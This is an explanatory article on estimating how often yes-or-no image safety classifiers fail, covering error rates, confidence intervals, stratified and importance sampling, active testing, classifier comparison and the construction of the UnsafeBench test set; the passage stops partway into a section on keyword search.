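# Measuring the failure rates of image safety classifiers that answer only yes or no

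## What does a yes-or-no classifier tell a tester, and what counts as a failure?

An image safety classifier is a model or service that decides whether a picture breaks a content policy, such as a ban on pornography or graphic violence. Websites run classifiers on the pictures their users upload, researchers run them on pictures collected from the web before training a model on them, and companies that offer image generators run them on each new picture before the user sees it. Academics, regulators and journalists outside the company often have only label-only access, which means they can submit pictures and see whether each one is flagged, but nothing more. They can still estimate how often the classifier fails, as long as they know the correct answers and state which failures they counted and out of how many pictures.

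### How a picture becomes a decision

Most classifiers compute a number, called the score, and compare it with a cut-off, called the threshold. Their designs differ mainly in how they compute the score.

One long-standing design is a neural network that learns from labelled pictures. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, examined a network of this kind that other researchers had used to clean image datasets. It gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for each of five classes: porn, hentai, sexy, drawings and neutral. A picture counts as NSFW ("not safe for work") if its porn score is above 0.7, so a picture with a very high hentai score and a low porn score passes.

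Other classifiers build on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a picture's embedding is close to those of words that describe it. LAION, an organisation that publishes large open image datasets, left CLIP unchanged and trained a small three-layer network on the embeddings of about 242,000 pictures. That network outputs a single score, again with a threshold of 0.7. The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, needs no training. It compares the embedding of each new picture with 17 stored text embeddings, each standing for an unwanted concept. If the picture is close enough to any of them, the user gets a black rectangle. Leu and colleagues point out that the developers did not disclose the 17 concepts, so even a user who has the whole program cannot look up what it is meant to catch.

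The newest design is a prompted vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes pictures as input. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes one from Google with 4 billion parameters. The input is a picture, the text of one policy, and the question whether the picture violates it, with an instruction to begin the answer with "Yes" or "No". The score comes from the likelihoods that the model assigns to those two words:

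score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of a word's likelihood, T is a setting that raises or lowers the contrast between the two words, and α is a small constant that pulls the score towards 0.5. If T is 1 and α is 0, likelihoods of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No" give a score of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Raising α to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.7/1.1, or 0.64. Rewriting the policy text produces a different classifier without retraining.

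Some companies now use models that reason before they answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a multimodal monitor trained to reason about a prompt's intent and about content policies. A model like that may have no obvious score.

### What the threshold throws away

The last step is simple. If C(I) is the score of picture I and t is the threshold, the decision is

y(I) = 1 (flagged) if C(I) > t, and 0 (not flagged) otherwise.

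With the threshold t at 0.7, scores of 0.71 and 0.99 produce the same label, and so do 0.69 and 0.01. A tester who sees only the label cannot tell which decisions were close. The tester also cannot work out which labels would change at a different threshold, which is usually the more serious loss.

In an invented example, a classifier scores ten pictures. The five unsafe ones score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40, and the five safe ones score 0.75, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier misses two unsafe pictures and wrongly flags one safe picture. At 0.35, it misses none and wrongly flags two. A tester who has the scores can count both kinds of error at any threshold, but a tester who has only the yes-or-no labels can count them only at the threshold the operator chose. If the results there are bad, the tester can't tell from the labels whether the classifier is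 poor at separating safe from unsafe pictures or the threshold is badly set. The difference matters because changing the threshold takes a minute, while fixing a poor classifier may require a new model.

Operators choose thresholds partly by convention. The text-only predecessor of ShieldGemma 2 flags at 0.5, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), while the two classifiers above flag at 0.7. Other operators do not publish their thresholds. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free service that classifies text and pictures, gives no exact thresholds but prints the full result for one frame of a war film. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. The threshold is therefore below 0.86 for violence and no lower than 0.38 for graphic violence.

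OpenAI's service also combines 13 categories into one overall flag, so a tester who sees only that flag cannot tell whether the problem was violence or sex. Only six of the categories work on pictures. A picture sent without text gets a score of 0 in the others, including hate, because the service does not assess pictures for them. A tester who submits hateful pictures and counts every pass as a mistake is measuring the service's scope rather than its accuracy.

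### What a tester may get to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the usual terms for a tester's access to a system. Black-box access means submitting inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as a few activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) or the probabilities behind each word. White-box access covers all of the model's weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output would shift if an input or weight changed), plus the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access is their term for information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as documentation, training data and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations.

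The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are not used consistently, though. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses much the same definitions, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a business that has the logs and system prompts of a model it rents but knows nothing about the model's internals. For classifiers, "black-box" is also too broad, because it covers both a service that returns only yes or no and one that returns a score to many decimal places. It is safer to name what the tester receives: labels only, coarse grades, scores, white-box access or documents.

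Several large services return more than a label. OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), which announced the current model, describes the scores as calibrated, meaning they should match the real probability of a violation. OpenAI also warns developers that it keeps upgrading the model and that rules built on the scores may need adjusting. Amazon Rekognition returns the names of the problems it detects, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. By default it omits any with a confidence below 50, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*, so an empty answer does not mean a confidence of zero.

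Google's and Microsoft's classifiers return grades. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy), each with a likelihood from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google (2016) explained that the system computes a score between 0 and 1 for each category but gives the customer only the word. The customer then decides which grade is high enough to act on. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, Azure AI Content Safety gives each image a severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6 in each of four categories, although it uses the full scale from 0 to 7 for text.

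Google's grades, Amazon's confidence and OpenAI's scores estimate how likely it is that the content is present, while Microsoft's severity rates how bad the consequences of showing it would be. A mildly suggestive photograph could correctly get a high likelihood from one service and a low severity from another, so a tester can't treat Google's "likely" as equivalent to Microsoft's "4".

Documentation can fill some of the gaps, but not reliably. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the moderation model's categories and outputs and, in general terms, its training data, but it gives accuracy figures only for text, not images. The gaps are larger in child safety. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, a person choosing between tools for detecting abuse imagery typically cannot find out which approach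 a vendor uses, let alone how well it performs.

### When the classifier sits inside a product

Label-only access is normal when the classifier is part of a larger product. OpenAI's image generator runs separate checks on the written request, then on the text and pictures that go into the generator, and finally on the finished picture. A user blocked by any of them may learn only that something went wrong. In a forum post, *API Issue*, a developer who had asked for six pictures reports receiving only an error message saying that the safety system had rejected the request. The developer adds that sometimes fewer pictures come back than requested, with no reason given.

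If a check on the wording stopped the request, the image classifier never received a picture to judge, so counting the refusal as a catch would overstate its performance. Casper and colleagues give input and output filters as an example of components that auditors can't study separately with black-box access. The company itself can measure each one. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), an automated grader found 685 pictures that broke policy. The image check caught 598 of them and the check on the request caught 529. Many were caught by both, so the combined total was 658. An outsider who sees only the final result can at best estimate the combined figure.

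### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Comparing the classifier's decision on a picture with the correct answer gives one of four outcomes. A flagged unsafe picture is a true positive, and an unflagged one is a false negative. A flagged safe picture is a false positive, and an unflagged one is a true negative. "Unsafe" always means unsafe under a particular written policy.

Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 pictures and the prevalence, the share that are unsafe, is 0.1%. Suppose also that the classifier misses 3% of the unsafe pictures and flags 1% of the safe ones.

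| | Truly unsafe: 1,000 | Truly safe: 999,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged: 10,960 | 970 true positives | 9,990 false positives |
| Not flagged: 989,040 | 30 false negatives | 989,010 true negatives |

The false negative rate is the number of misses divided by the number of unsafe pictures, which here is 30/1,000, or 3%. Many papers report its complement, recall, which is 97% here. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of safe pictures, which is 9,990/999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 970/10,960, or about 9%. Both error rates are small, but about ten flags are wrong for every one that is right because safe pictures outnumber unsafe ones by 999 to 1.

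Precision depends on prevalence in a way that can be written out. With prevalence p,

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR],

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. If 40% of the pictures were unsafe and both error rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 9% to over 98%. Test sets often look like this second case. Google's internal test set for *ShieldGemma 2* has roughly 500 pictures for each policy, and between 32% and 67% of them are unsafe. A precision figure from such a set does not carry over to a website where violations are rare.

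F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Like precision, it depends on prevalence. It is 16% in the example and would be 98% at 40% prevalence. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less useful for rare content. It is about 99.0% in the example, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

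The two error rates are a better basis for comparison because they don't change just because the mix of safe and unsafe pictures does. They still depend on which safe and unsafe pictures the tester picks. Leu and colleagues ran LAION's classifier on 11,685 harmless pictures without people, and it flagged one. It flagged 7.5% of harmless captioned pictures of people from the web. They could not compute a false negative rate because they lacked properly labelled unsafe pictures, and they warn that a low false positive rate is not a success if the classifier achieves it by letting unsafe pictures through.

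### Why a failure rate needs a denominator

The website example contains several correct figures that someone could call the failure rate, and each measures something different. The classifier misses 3% of the unsafe pictures, and those misses make up 0.003% of all pictures. It wrongly flags 1% of the safe pictures, and those wrong flags make up 91% of all flags.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts written to provoke violations, in both a standard mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons before it generates an image. In standard mode, 27 unsafe images would have got past both checks, compared with 58 in thinking mode.

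| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged unsafe | 685 | 464 |
| Missed by both checks | 27 | 58 |
| Misses as a share of unsafe pictures | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The checks missed about three times as large a share of the unsafe pictures in thinking mode as in standard mode. As a share of all pictures, slightly fewer unsafe ones got through in thinking mode, because the generator produced far fewer of them in the first place. The first percentage measures how good the filter is, and the second measures how often a hostile prompt ends in an unsafe picture. Neither measures how often ordinary users see one, and OpenAI cautions that the test prompts do not represent normal traffic. The failure rate also depends on which component is measured. The image check alone missed 87 of the 685 unsafe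 pictures in standard mode, or 12.7%.

For the successor, ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 1.09% of the hostile prompts led the main model to produce an unsafe picture that the checks would not have blocked. This is a share of all those prompts, so it should be compared with the 0.9%, not the 3.9%. It can't be used to calculate the false negative rate reliably, because the published count of blocked cases covers prompts that ended with no picture shown, and some of those might have produced a harmless picture.

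## How many yes-or-no answers does it take to measure a failure rate?

A failure rate from a test is an estimate, because a different batch of pictures could have produced a different count. The number of pictures a tester needs depends mainly on how rare the failures are. If a classifier misses 10% of unsafe pictures, testing it on about 400 unsafe pictures is enough to measure that rate to within three percentage points. Measuring a rate of 0.01% with the same relative precision takes nearly 430,000.

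### From a count of misses to an interval

Suppose a tester draws n unsafe pictures at random from a much larger collection, and the classifier's true false negative rate on that collection is p. Each picture then behaves like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "miss" with probability p, and the number of misses, X, follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

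The same formula covers the false positive rate, with safe pictures in place of unsafe ones and wrong flags in place of misses. It assumes the reference labels are right. If a model supplied them, its mistakes bias the result, and the tester needs a correction such as the one in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The formula also assumes independent draws, so sending one picture ten times does not count as ten draws.

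If the classifier misses 12 of 400 unsafe pictures, the estimated rate p̂ is 12/400, or 3.0%. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that should produce a range containing the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The method's coverage is the share of tests in which the range actually contains the true rate.

The textbook method, the Wald interval, treats the estimate as if it followed a normal distribution:

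p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

For 12 misses in 400, this gives 1.3% to 4.7%. The Wilson interval starts from the same approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p, not from the estimate. It keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[k + z²/2 ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

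With k = 12 and n = 400, the interval is (13.92 ± 6.96)/403.84, or 1.7% to 5.2%. The formula has much the same effect as adding four imaginary pictures to the test, two missed and two caught. The interval extends further above the observed 3.0% than below it, which makes sense for a rate that cannot fall below zero.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit, 1.6%, is the failure rate at which 12 or more misses would have a 2.5% probability. Its upper limit, 5.2%, is the rate at which 12 or fewer misses would have that probability. Statistical software computes the limits from the beta distribution, as the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

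Clopper-Pearson coverage never drops below 95%, but the intervals are often wider than necessary, so Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no data. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, considers both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reasonable. Wilson is a sensible default, and Clopper-Pearson suits claims where overstating the certainty would have serious consequences.

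### Where the normal approximation fails

When failures are rare, the Wald interval can include negative failure rates, which are impossible. In the test described earlier, LAION's classifier flagged one of 11,685 harmless pictures without people. The Wald interval for that false positive rate runs from −0.008% to 0.025%. The Wilson interval runs from 0.002% to 0.048%, so its upper limit is nearly twice as high.

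The interval can also look sensible but miss the true rate far too often. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Coverage drops because about 15% of samples of this size contain exactly one failure. The interval for those samples ends just above 0.5% at 591 items and just below it at 592, where it no longer contains the true rate.

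Many textbooks allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of failures and successes are both at least 5, or in stricter versions 10. A tester can't check that condition without knowing the true rate. Brown and colleagues also proved that even when both numbers meet the minimum, coverage can be as low as 87.5% for a minimum of 5 and 92.6% for a minimum of 10, however large the sample.

Bowyer and colleagues recently found the same weakness in less extreme conditions. They simulated AI evaluations of 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They consider the normal approximation adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but when failures are rare, the number of failures is a better guide to its accuracy than the number of pictures. In the example from Brown and colleagues,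 coverage is still only 89.8% at 1,876 items, with about nine expected failures.

### Zero misses, and how many pictures to plan for

If a classifier catches all 300 unsafe pictures in a test, the estimated false negative rate is 0% and the Wald interval has no width at all. Yet a classifier with a true miss rate of p would catch all 300 with probability (1 − p)^300. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only those rates that make this probability less than 5%. The limit comes from

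(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/300, or 1%. In general, if a classifier misses none of n unsafe pictures, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A classifier that catches all 300 unsafe pictures in a test could therefore still miss nearly 10,000 in a million. This limit is one-sided, whereas the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, has an upper limit of 1.2%.

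To estimate a rate rather than just set a ceiling on it, a tester has to see some failures. If the interval should reach no further than a fraction r of the rate on either side, the required number of pictures is roughly

n = z²(1 − p) / (p × r²)

This formula uses the normal approximation, which is good enough for planning, but the final result should come with a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval.

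| True failure rate | Pictures without a failure needed to rule out a rate this high | Pictures needed to estimate it to within half its value | Pictures needed to estimate it to within a tenth of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 140 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,500 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15,000 | 384,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 154,000 | 3.8 million |

The number of pictures needed grows about tenfold from each row to the next, but the expected number of failures hardly changes, staying at about 15 in the third column and between 350 and 385 in the last. A tester can therefore quickly judge how precise a published rate is from the number of failures behind it. A rate based on 15 failures could easily be off by half, whatever the size of the test set.

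At still lower rates, plain random testing becomes impractical. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error of one tenth of the rate takes about 10 million runs. *SCARCE* (2026), which lists misclassification by vision models among its examples of rare events, gives the same figure. A 95% interval extending one tenth of the rate each way would take almost four times as many runs, because a 95% interval extends nearly two standard errors each way.

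All of these numbers refer to pictures of the relevant kind. Anglin notes that the sample size for recall is the number of items that people have labelled positive, whether or not the classifier caught them. If a quarter of the items are positive, the tester therefore has to label four items for every positive one needed. On the website in the earlier example, where one picture in 1,000 was unsafe, finding 1,500 unsafe pictures by random sampling would mean reviewing about 1.5 million pictures.

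### Stratified sampling

A tester who can't afford those numbers can look harder where failures are likely and then correct for having done so. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the collection into groups (strata), tests some pictures from each, and weights each group's result by its share of the collection:

estimated rate = W₁ × m₁/n₁ + W₂ × m₂/n₂ + …

W is a group's share of the collection, n is the number of pictures tested from it, and m is the number of misses among them. The groups must be defined using information available before the test, such as a picture's source or its score from a different, open classifier.

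In an invented example, a tester has 10,000 pictures known to be unsafe and can make at most 400 queries. An open classifier gives high-confidence scores to 9,000 of the pictures and low-confidence scores to the other 1,000. The tester draws 200 pictures at random from each group.

| Group | Share of collection | Pictures tested | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
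| Borderline | 10% | 200 | 50 | 25% |

The estimated false negative rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 25% = 2.95%. Dividing the 51 misses by 400 would give 12.75%, more than four times as high, because borderline pictures make up half the test but only a tenth of the collection.

The standard error of the weighted estimate is √(ΣW²p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with one term for each group. Here it is 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.85 for 400 pictures drawn at random from the whole collection. Random sampling would need about 970 queries to match that precision. The weighted estimate is sensitive to the clear group, where one more miss would raise it by 0.45 points. If that group had no misses, its estimated rate in the formula would be exactly zero, although the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5%.

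Gains of this size are realistic. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulates a text classifier looking for a rare topic. Drawing 60 items from each of ten strata and reweighting them made the variance of the recall estimate almost three times smaller than random sampling did. But strata that have little to do with the errors don't help. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) grouped handwritten digits by predicted class and found no improvement over random sampling when each group was sampled in proportion to its size, without oversampling the difficult ones.

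### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each picture its own chance of selection instead of putting pictures into groups. If P(x) is the chance of drawing picture x under ordinary random sampling and Q(x) is the chance the tester actually gives it, then

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ f(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

where f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure on a picture that was five times as likely as usual to come up counts as one fifth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every picture that might cause a failure has some chance of selection.

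A bad choice of the sampling distribution Q can make the estimate worse than plain random sampling. If Q makes a picture 20 times less likely to be drawn than usual, and the classifier misses that picture in a sample of 400, the miss counts as 20 misses and adds five percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The usual safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the sample by plain random sampling. If that share is 10%, no failure can count more than ten times.

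Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that on handwritten digits, where the model was wrong about 1% of the time, importance sampling with 100 labels cut the mean squared error to roughly an eighth of that from random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, it did no better than random sampling and possibly slightly worse. Combining it with strata reduced the error there by about 40%, but with 80 labels on another set of digits, importance sampling alone did better than the combination.

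In these experiments, each picture's chance of selection came from the scores of the classifier under test. A tester who sees only yes-or-no answers doesn't have those scores. The tester can use an open classifier's scores instead, but they help only if the same pictures tend to be hard for both classifiers.

Kim and colleagues use only right-or-wrong outcomes, without scores. Their method starts with random inputs and gradually shifts the sampling towards inputs that share features with those that caused failures. They tested it on language models solving mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

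When failures were that concentrated, the method could save a lot of work. The largest saving was a factor of 156, but most were below ten. For one problem on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 2.6% of the time, there was no real saving, because the failures were spread out. Using the method on an image classifier would require test pictures whose features a tester can vary systematically, and failures that cluster around some of those features. The mathematics results don't show that image classifiers fail in this way.

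### Active testing and the bias it must correct

Active testing also uses the answers so far to choose the next picture. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the correct labels. They then favour pictures that the classifier is likely to get wrong, according to the surrogate's predictions. After each new label, they can retrain the surrogate and update which pictures they favour.

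A plain average over pictures chosen like this would overstate the failure rate, since the difficult ones come up too often. Kossen and colleagues remove the bias by multiplying the m-th result by the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

N is the number of pictures in the pool, M is the total number the tester will label, and q is the probability with which the tester chose this picture from those remaining. If every remaining picture had the same chance, the weight is 1. In a pool of 10,000 with 400 labels, a first picture chosen with five times that chance gets a weight of 0.23, and one chosen with a fifth of it gets 4.84. The choice has to stay random, because weighting can't correct for pictures that had no chance of selection, as happens when a tester always takes the most doubtful one.

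This method works with yes-or-no answers alone, because it only has to compare the surrogate's predictions with the classifier's decisions. The published version assumes that the tester can easily run the classifier on the whole pool but that correct labels are hard to get. If the correct labels are known and queries are limited, the surrogate has to predict the classifier's decisions instead, and the same weights apply.

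Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add a second source of information: a model that labels the entire pool cheaply but imperfectly. For each picture, let e be 1 if the classifier is wrong according to the correct label, and let ẽ be 1 if it is wrong according to the cheap label. The average of ẽ over the whole pool is ē. Instead of averaging v × e, they average

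v × [e − λ(ẽ − ē)]

The difference ẽ − ē averages zero over the pool, so subtracting it does not bias the estimate, however poor the cheap labels are. If the cheap labels are good, subtracting it also cancels much of the random variation. The constant λ sets how strong the correction is. As a rule of thumb, λ = 1 helps if the estimates from the two kinds of label have a correlation above 0.5, and the more cautious λ = 0.5 helps if it is above 0.25. The method estimated error more accurately than earlier methods on tables of numerical data and on image classification.

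Adaptive methods are less attractive when the budget is very small. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) criticises earlier approaches for needing hundreds or thousands of labels before they become useful. For a first test of an unfamiliar classifier, a stratified sample is easier to plan and easier for others to check, and its results can guide a more adaptive second round.

### Near-duplicates shrink the sample

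Test sets often contain several frames from one video, or crops and re-uploads of one photograph. If the classifier misses one of them, it will probably miss the others too, so 400 such pictures carry less information than 400 unrelated ones. Survey statisticians express the loss as the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size it is approximately

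design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of pictures in a group. The intra-group correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the total number of pictures divided by the design effect.

Suppose the 400 unsafe pictures in the first example are 100 groups of four near-duplicates, with ρ = 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, so the effective sample is about 118 pictures. The estimate is still 3.0%, but the Wilson interval widens from 1.7%–5.2% to 1.1%–7.9%. Anglin recommends a further adjustment for the number of groups, which makes almost no difference with 100 groups but would cut the effective sample by another quarter with ten.

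The cluster bootstrap gets an interval without a formula for the variance. In this example, the tester would:

1. draw 100 groups at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all;
2. keep every picture in the chosen groups and calculate the miss rate;
3. repeat this a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

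The cluster bootstrap is unreliable when there are few groups or few failures. If the original test has no misses, every resample also has none, and the interval has zero width. Anglin simulated a text classifier that was right 90% of the time, with several texts from each person. With about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 90% of the time. Resampling the texts within each person as well as the people helped, as did adding one imaginary person with one success and one failure.

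Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave correct coverage at every sample size they tried. Anglin later found in simulations that a simpler method, a Wilson interval with both adjustments, also came close to 95% coverage. Both methods require the tester to find the near-duplicates first.

### One point on the ROC curve

Testing more pictures makes the estimates of the two error rates more precise, but it doesn't reveal how the classifier would perform at another threshold. A tester who has the classifier's scores can vary the threshold and plot the share of unsafe pictures caught against the share of safe pictures wrongly flagged. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and a tester who sees only yes-or-no answers gets a single point on it.

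In the ten-picture example from the previous section, the classifier caught 60% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 20% of the safe ones at a threshold of 0.7. These rates give only one point on the curve. A common summary of the whole curve is the area under it, which is the probability that a random unsafe picture scores higher than a random safe one. The area is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The curve can never fall as the threshold drops, so the area under a curve through this point must be between 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.92. The yes-or-no labels are therefore compatible with anything from a useless ranking to a very good one. The area calculated from the scores is 0.88.

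A service that returns grades gives a few more points. Azure's four severity levels for images would provide three useful thresholds, for example.

### When one classifier is better than another

One point per classifier is sometimes enough for a comparison. If classifier A has a lower false negative rate and a lower false positive rate than classifier B, A dominates B, meaning that A is better regardless of the prevalence of unsafe images or how harmful each kind of mistake is. This comparison applies only to the two products at their current settings. B's underlying model might still be better with another threshold.

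In the invented figures below, A dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other.

| Classifier | False negative rate | False positive rate | F1 at 0.1% prevalence | F1 at 40% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 1% | 16.2% | 97.7% |
| B | 5% | 1.5% | 11.2% | 96.3% |
| C | 1% | 2% | 9.0% | 98.0% |

Choosing between A and C means deciding how bad a miss is compared with a wrong flag. With prevalence p, the expected cost per picture is

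p × FNR × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × FPR × cost of a wrong flag

C's miss rate on unsafe pictures is two percentage points lower, but its rate of wrongly flagging safe ones is one point higher. C therefore does less harm overall when a miss is more than 0.5 × (1 − p)/p times as harmful as a wrong flag, where p is the prevalence of unsafe pictures. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a miss has to be about 500 times as harmful. At 40%, C does less harm even if a miss is slightly less harmful than a wrong flag. A website that mostly receives holiday photographs and a team sorting already reported pictures could reasonably choose different classifiers.

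F1 hides this choice. In terms of the two error rates, it is

F1 = 2p(1 − FNR) / [p(2 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

C comes last when unsafe pictures are rare, because the term with the false positive rate dominates the denominator, and first when they are common, because that term matters much less. The classifiers are the same in both cases, so F1 ranks them partly by how well they suit the mix of pictures in the test set. If testers report both error rates and the prevalence, readers can calculate F1, or the expected cost, for their own circumstances.

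### Two classifiers on the same pictures

Comparing two classifiers on the same pictures takes fewer queries than testing them on separate sets, because both get the same easy and difficult cases. Suppose A misses 12 of 400 unsafe pictures and another classifier, D, misses 24. Their Wilson intervals, 1.7% to 5.2% and 4.1% to 8.8%, overlap, but that isn't enough to tell whether the difference could be chance, because the intervals don't account for which pictures each classifier missed.

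| | D caught it | D missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A caught it | 373 | 15 |
| A missed it | 3 | 9 |

McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses only the pictures on which the classifiers disagree. On the other 382, they were both right or both wrong, which says nothing about which is better. If their true miss rates were equal, each of the 18 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 is then

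2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2^18 ≈ 0.0075

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 18 disagreements could go against A, and the factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so D very probably misses more. With more disagreements, testers often use the approximation (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two disagreement counts, and compare it with 3.84 for a test at the 5% level. Here it is 144/18, or 8, which is above 3.84.

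The test doesn't give the size of the difference, so a tester should report that as well. In this example, D misses 3.0 percentage points more than A, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.9 to 5.1. This interval again relies on the normal approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals for paired comparisons were too narrow in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian version. Near-duplicates also reduce the number of independent disagreements. If the 15 pictures that only D missed were frames from two videos, they would amount to little more than two.

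## Where do the test pictures and the correct answers come from?

The formulas in the previous section assume that the test pictures are a random sample from a larger collection and that the reference labels, the answers that count as correct, are true. A confidence interval shows only how far chance could have moved the result. If the tester collected unusually easy pictures, or the people labelling them misread the policy, a bigger test narrows the interval but doesn't correct the error.

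### Building UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) documented each step of building a test set of about 10,000 pictures. It defined "unsafe" using the 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy for the image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking, illegal activity, deception, political, health and spam.

They split the policy's definitions into search terms and had a language model, Vicuna-33b, write ten specific examples for each category. This gave them 158 keywords, between 12 and 16 per category. They then searched for matching pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned pictures from the web, and in Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Removing duplicates left 12,932 pictures.

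Three members of the team labelled the pictures. Two of them independently marked each picture as safe, unsafe or "not applicable", which mostly meant it was too blurry to judge or contained unreadable text. When they disagreed, the third person also labelled the picture and the majority decided. In a second round, the annotators gave each unsafe picture one category, choosing the main one if several applied. The team then dropped the "not applicable" pictures.

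| | LAION-5B | Lexica | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3,228 | 2,870 | 6,098 |
| Unsafe | 1,832 | 2,216 | 4,048 |
| Excluded as unclear | 755 | 2,031 | 2,786 |
| Fleiss' kappa (agreement between annotators) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

### What a keyword search does to the error rates

Searching by keyword finds rare pictures with far less work than random sampling, but it changes what both error rates mean.

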